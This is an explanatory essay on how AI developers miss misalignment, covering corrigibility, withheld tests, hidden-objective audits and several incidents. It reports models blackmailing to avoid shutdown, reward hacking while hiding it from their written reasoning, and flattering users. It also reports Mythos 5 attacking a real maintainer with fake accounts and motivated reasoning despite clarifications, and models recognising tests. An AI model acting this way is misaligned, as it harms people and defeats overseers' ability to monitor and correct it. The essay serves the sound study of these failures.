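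Even a perfect verifier would need a formally stated property to verify. It is easy to write a formula for "the network gives this image the same label if a few pixels change", but not for "humanity survives the deployment of this system". Critch and Krueger expect that formal safety criteria for whole societies would need input from other research directions, including models of human beliefs and thinking. A proof using such criteria would depend on the accuracy of those models.

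### Preventing misalignment and limiting its harm

Preference learning (Direction 6) is meant to prevent misalignment by having a system work out what people want, since better recognition would not make a system safer by itself. The system has to balance literal obedience against independent judgment. A factory system told to make as many paperclips as possible should not convert everything within reach into paperclips, but its owner will replace it if it makes none. In a real case, researchers rewarded a program for its score in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race.

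One approach treats the task as a cooperative game. The person and the system share a goal that only the person knows, and the system infers the goal from the person's actions. This goes wrong if the system assumes that people always know what they are doing. In an example from Direction 7, on inferring human beliefs, a doctor prescribes penicillin without knowing the patient is allergic to it. An observer who assumes the doctor knows about the allergy may conclude that the doctor wants to harm the patient.

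Later work shows how hard it can be to tell what a model has learned. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on different descriptions of the values they should have, then fine-tuned them on identical data about cheese preferences. The models then showed different preferences in areas such as art and transportation. A developer who looked only at the fine-tuning data could not have predicted which preferences each model would show. More encouragingly, OpenAI found that rewarding models for beneficial traits improved their behavior in situations well beyond those used in training, and that the improvement persisted when people tried to steer them toward harm.

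Corrigibility (Direction 10) is a safeguard for when the goal is still wrong, since a corrigible system accepts correction even if its goal gives it a reason to resist. One way to encourage this is to leave the system uncertain about its goal. Suppose a system gives an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the user knows the action's actual value and can stop it, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 6, so the system does better by leaving the off switch alone. But if the system is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by letting the user decide. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that a system with the wrong kind of uncertainty may still resist correction, and other researchers found that too much uncertainty makes a system less useful.

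Corrigibility could reduce the risk of type 1c even if developers miss a fault, because a system that people can reliably stop is not prepotent. This depends on the developers being right that they can stop it.

Purpose inheritance (Direction 18) extends the problem to systems that other systems create, whether deliberately, as a tool someone is using, or by accident. An automated training program might be harmless and still help produce an MPAI. Critch and Krueger describe two responses. Developers could build systems that never create others, or they could ensure that each system passes on a commitment to human survival to any system it creates. Both responses need a definition of "creating" a system. The standard theory offers little help because it assumes a clear boundary between a system and its surroundings, while a real program can copy itself, or parts of itself, across that boundary.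 The second response also has a drawback, since methods that succeed in passing on this commitment could pass on other purposes too.

### How the same research could raise the risk

Several of the proposed research directions could create false confidence in methods that work only on weaker systems. Transparency tools could let engineers build more complex systems, until the systems become too complex for the tools. Calibrated safety reports may be harder to produce for a system that can plan to deceive its assessors. A shutdown command may work on every simple program but fail on a system that has already copied itself elsewhere.

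If people reward an AI system for explanations they find convincing, they train it to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. Critch and Krueger cite a program that explained its image classifications in plain language, though its explanations did not always match how it had classified the images. The same concern applies to newer methods, such as training language models to answer questions about their own internal activity, which Anthropic lists among its work from December 2025. Developers need some independent way to check the answers.

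Models of human beliefs and thinking (Directions 7 and 8) could help a system understand what people want, but also what would convince them of something false. A system that was already prepotent for other reasons might only have to fool the few people who decide whether to deploy it, rather than all of society.

### The case for withheld tests

Publishing every safety test is also risky. Machine learning researchers keep some data out of training because a program can do well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Critch and Krueger argue that, similarly, developers who have all the tests while they design a system may fix only the faults those tests detect, whether or not they mean to cheat. They conclude that for very high-stakes uses, some criteria should always be hidden from the designers and used only in the final decision on deployment.

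An experiment at Anthropic supports this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sometimes behaved unethically in a test of fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training it on similar scenarios first lowered the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%, and better-written responses lowered it to about 3%. But this kind of training did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. A team with only the original test would have thought the problem nearly solved. The researchers also trained a model to advise *users* on ethical dilemmas, which gave the same improvement on the original test and better results on a separate assessment.

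Withholding tests is practical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a verification contest in which participants had to finalize their tools' settings before the organizers released the final test sets. For AI safety, Critch and Krueger suggest that an independent institution could keep detailed models of human behavior private and use them to simulate how a new system would treat people.

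Outsiders cannot easily check whether a hidden test is any good. Repeated attempts also make the test less reliable. Suppose a misaligned system has a 25% chance of passing, and each time it fails, its developers revise it without correcting the real fault and try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. The institution would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new tests.

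In Direction 20, Critch and Krueger consider giving a system "self-indication uncertainty", an awareness that it may be one of many copies and may be running in a test. A system that is unsure might accept a shutdown command, because refusing in a test would end any chance of deployment. But the same uncertainty could also lead to evaluation awareness, which can invalidate a test even if the questions were hidden from both the system and its developers.

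## What audits of trained models and released systems have shown

Nobody has built a prepotent AI, so no experiment can show how often developers would miss one that humanity could not survive. Existing models do provide evidence about whether developers notice misalignment in the ordinary sense, meaning goals or habits they did not intend. No known case comes near the survival threshold in ARCHES, but checks that have failed on existing models could fail in the same ways on more powerful systems.

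Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether others can find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often others miss it. The rest comes from faults that arose unintentionally, and nobody has a complete list of those to check against.

### Searching for planted goals

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a game in which the task is to find a model's hidden objective. The researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The language model first learned from invented documents that reward models have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It went on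 to exploit others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggested that it had a general goal and not just a set of separate habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Four teams and one model make a small sample, and the fourth team had different members as well as less access. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later game in which auditors who could only query the models also failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed in tests. That is discouraging for outside reviewers, who often get no more access. Developers have full access to their own models, so the three successes are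 more relevant to type 1c. However, the training data those teams could search included documents describing the biases the model exploited, and a goal that arose by accident is unlikely to come with such documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version of the game, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

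The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second model to write many different passages for the audited model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed the behavior. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the more effective training against confessing. In that hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

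Tools for reading a model's internal activity did less well than the best prompting tools, though they sometimes helped a lot. In one set of 16 runs, the agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation once, but with a tool that breaks the model's activity down into interpretable features, it did so eight times. In other cases the agent had the evidence and misread it. Summaries of conversations with one model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook this for flattery and missed the planted behavior.

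These rates don't estimate how many real faults an audit would find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind leaves compact traces, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. The agent also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor doesn't. On the other hand, a naturally misaligned model may not have been trained against confessing, and a company auditing its own model would use a much stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5. The evidence is stronger that a tool can work well on one type of model and fail on another. Developers don't know which type a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

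### Misalignment that arises in training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) examined a fault closer to one that could arise naturally. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a training task is scored, for example by making a program appear to pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model information about such exploits and trained it on real programming tasks where the exploits worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as cooperating with malicious users and, in about 12% of trials of one test, trying to sabotage AI safety research.

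MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, which involve many steps and the use of software tools. A team that tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training was effective, as was preventing the cheating, but a team has to know that it needs these measures.

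The researchers had told this model about the exploits. In a later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they trained a large model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's released models. This is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause serious misalignment. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because normal training would mix flawed tasks with sound ones.

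Anthropic's record of catching such flaws is mixed. It did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. In February 2026 it noticed signs of reward hacking in another model, Mythos Preview, and discarded three days of training. By spring, its staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them, and in April the company froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

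Training can also damage the evidence developers rely on. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

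*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's full safety report. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

To estimate roughly how misleading the reasoning had become, suppose that the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts and that the model took 100 at the start.

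| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Developers who counted only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10%, while the true number rose by about a quarter. If they had instead tracked how often words related to reward hacking appeared, they would have seen a fall of 61%.

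The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the mistake is not unusual. Anthropic found that some of its own runs had also trained on a model's reasoning by accident, and traced this to several software errors.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering chatbot described earlier as a case outside the ARCHES classification has a real counterpart. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this behavior.

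The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably increased it because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Critch and Russell's fictional story of the email assistant describes a similar mechanism.

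Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behavior, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured flattery, even though OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage it and employees had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on these impressions alone, and released it because of the positive signals from users.

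The company watched early use for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check because, like the training, it relied on people's ratings. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on those ratings will flatter, and people in a trial will rate it highly too. The expert testers were the only reviewers in this account who applied a different standard, and OpenAI overruled them. The company has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about behavior even when the metrics look good.

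Whether this counts as *unrecognized* misalignment depends on how much suspicion amounts to recognition. The testers sensed a problem, but no one had identified it as flattery. OpenAI could correct the mistake by withdrawing the model within days, which would by definition be impossible with a prepotent system.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The institute told the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and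 organizations.

In the worst run of a UK cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that explained the attack. They recreated the moment before it in a simulation with no internet connection. Models on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier progress. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

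After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked, saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when they added an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question. Developers who judge a model by its answers about right and wrong could therefore be badly mistaken about how it behaves.

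Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. The most common one in Mythos 5's answers was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All 15 supported the conclusion that would let the model continue the attack. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favored conclusions that help complete a task. They describe their evidence for that cause as indirect because they lacked details of the training.

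In a similar incident, Anthropic found that the system it uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Anthropic had recognized two faults in its models but did not prevent the conduct that followed from them. In August 2026 it wrote that its preliminary investigation pointed to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and that its earlier system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) had described both. It did not adequately monitor tests, especially those run by outside partners, and generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterward.

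Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". But it separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that some forms of it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A model that condemns an attack when asked about it but carries it out during a long task seems to have this context-dependent kind of misalignment.

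To see whether the incident was a fluke, the UK AISI researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they also looked at the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
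| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it ran into difficulties or expected to. It might well attack if that were easier, so its score is less reassuring than it looks. Results also vary greatly between tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 30%. The two tests measured different actions, but a developer who had only the 0.3% figure for Mythos 5.1 would have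 a very different picture of it.

These results all come from hacking exercises under deliberately permissive conditions, which UK AISI noted do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. The results show tendencies in the models, but not how often a product with safeguards would act on them.

### How often models recognize a test

The newer Anthropic models in the table attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. In their replays of the original incident, a model that suspected such a test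 generally didn't attack.

Suspecting that the surroundings are fake may have the opposite effect. A model might attack more readily if it believes everyone involved is simulated, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its software tools' results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. That makes Astra's 32% hard to interpret. But a model can also mistake real surroundings for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI has found that models express this belief in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

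Most of these percentages come from what models wrote in their reasoning, so they leave out any suspicion a model did not write down. The Google run shows that the omitted share can be large. In 2020, ARCHES raised the possibility that a system might consider whether it was being tested, but nobody could measure this then.

### The cases that nobody has found

Every real case described here is known because somebody noticed it. The GPT-4o update changed the tone of a product that many people used every day, and Mythos 5 left traces in transcripts and on a public website. A fault that appeared rarely, or only in ways that people liked, would have been much less likely to be noticed. The known cases can therefore show how developers miss faults for a while, but not what share of faults they never find.

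Searching old records helps somewhat. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for an outside reviewer found a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

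That result is reassuring about the kind of incident Anthropic was looking for. But the search would not have caught misconduct that involved no internet access. It also relied on one Claude model to judge the work of others, and that model may have accepted some of the same bad justifications. AI companies disclosed a run of incidents in the summer of 2026, perhaps partly because they had begun to search harder.
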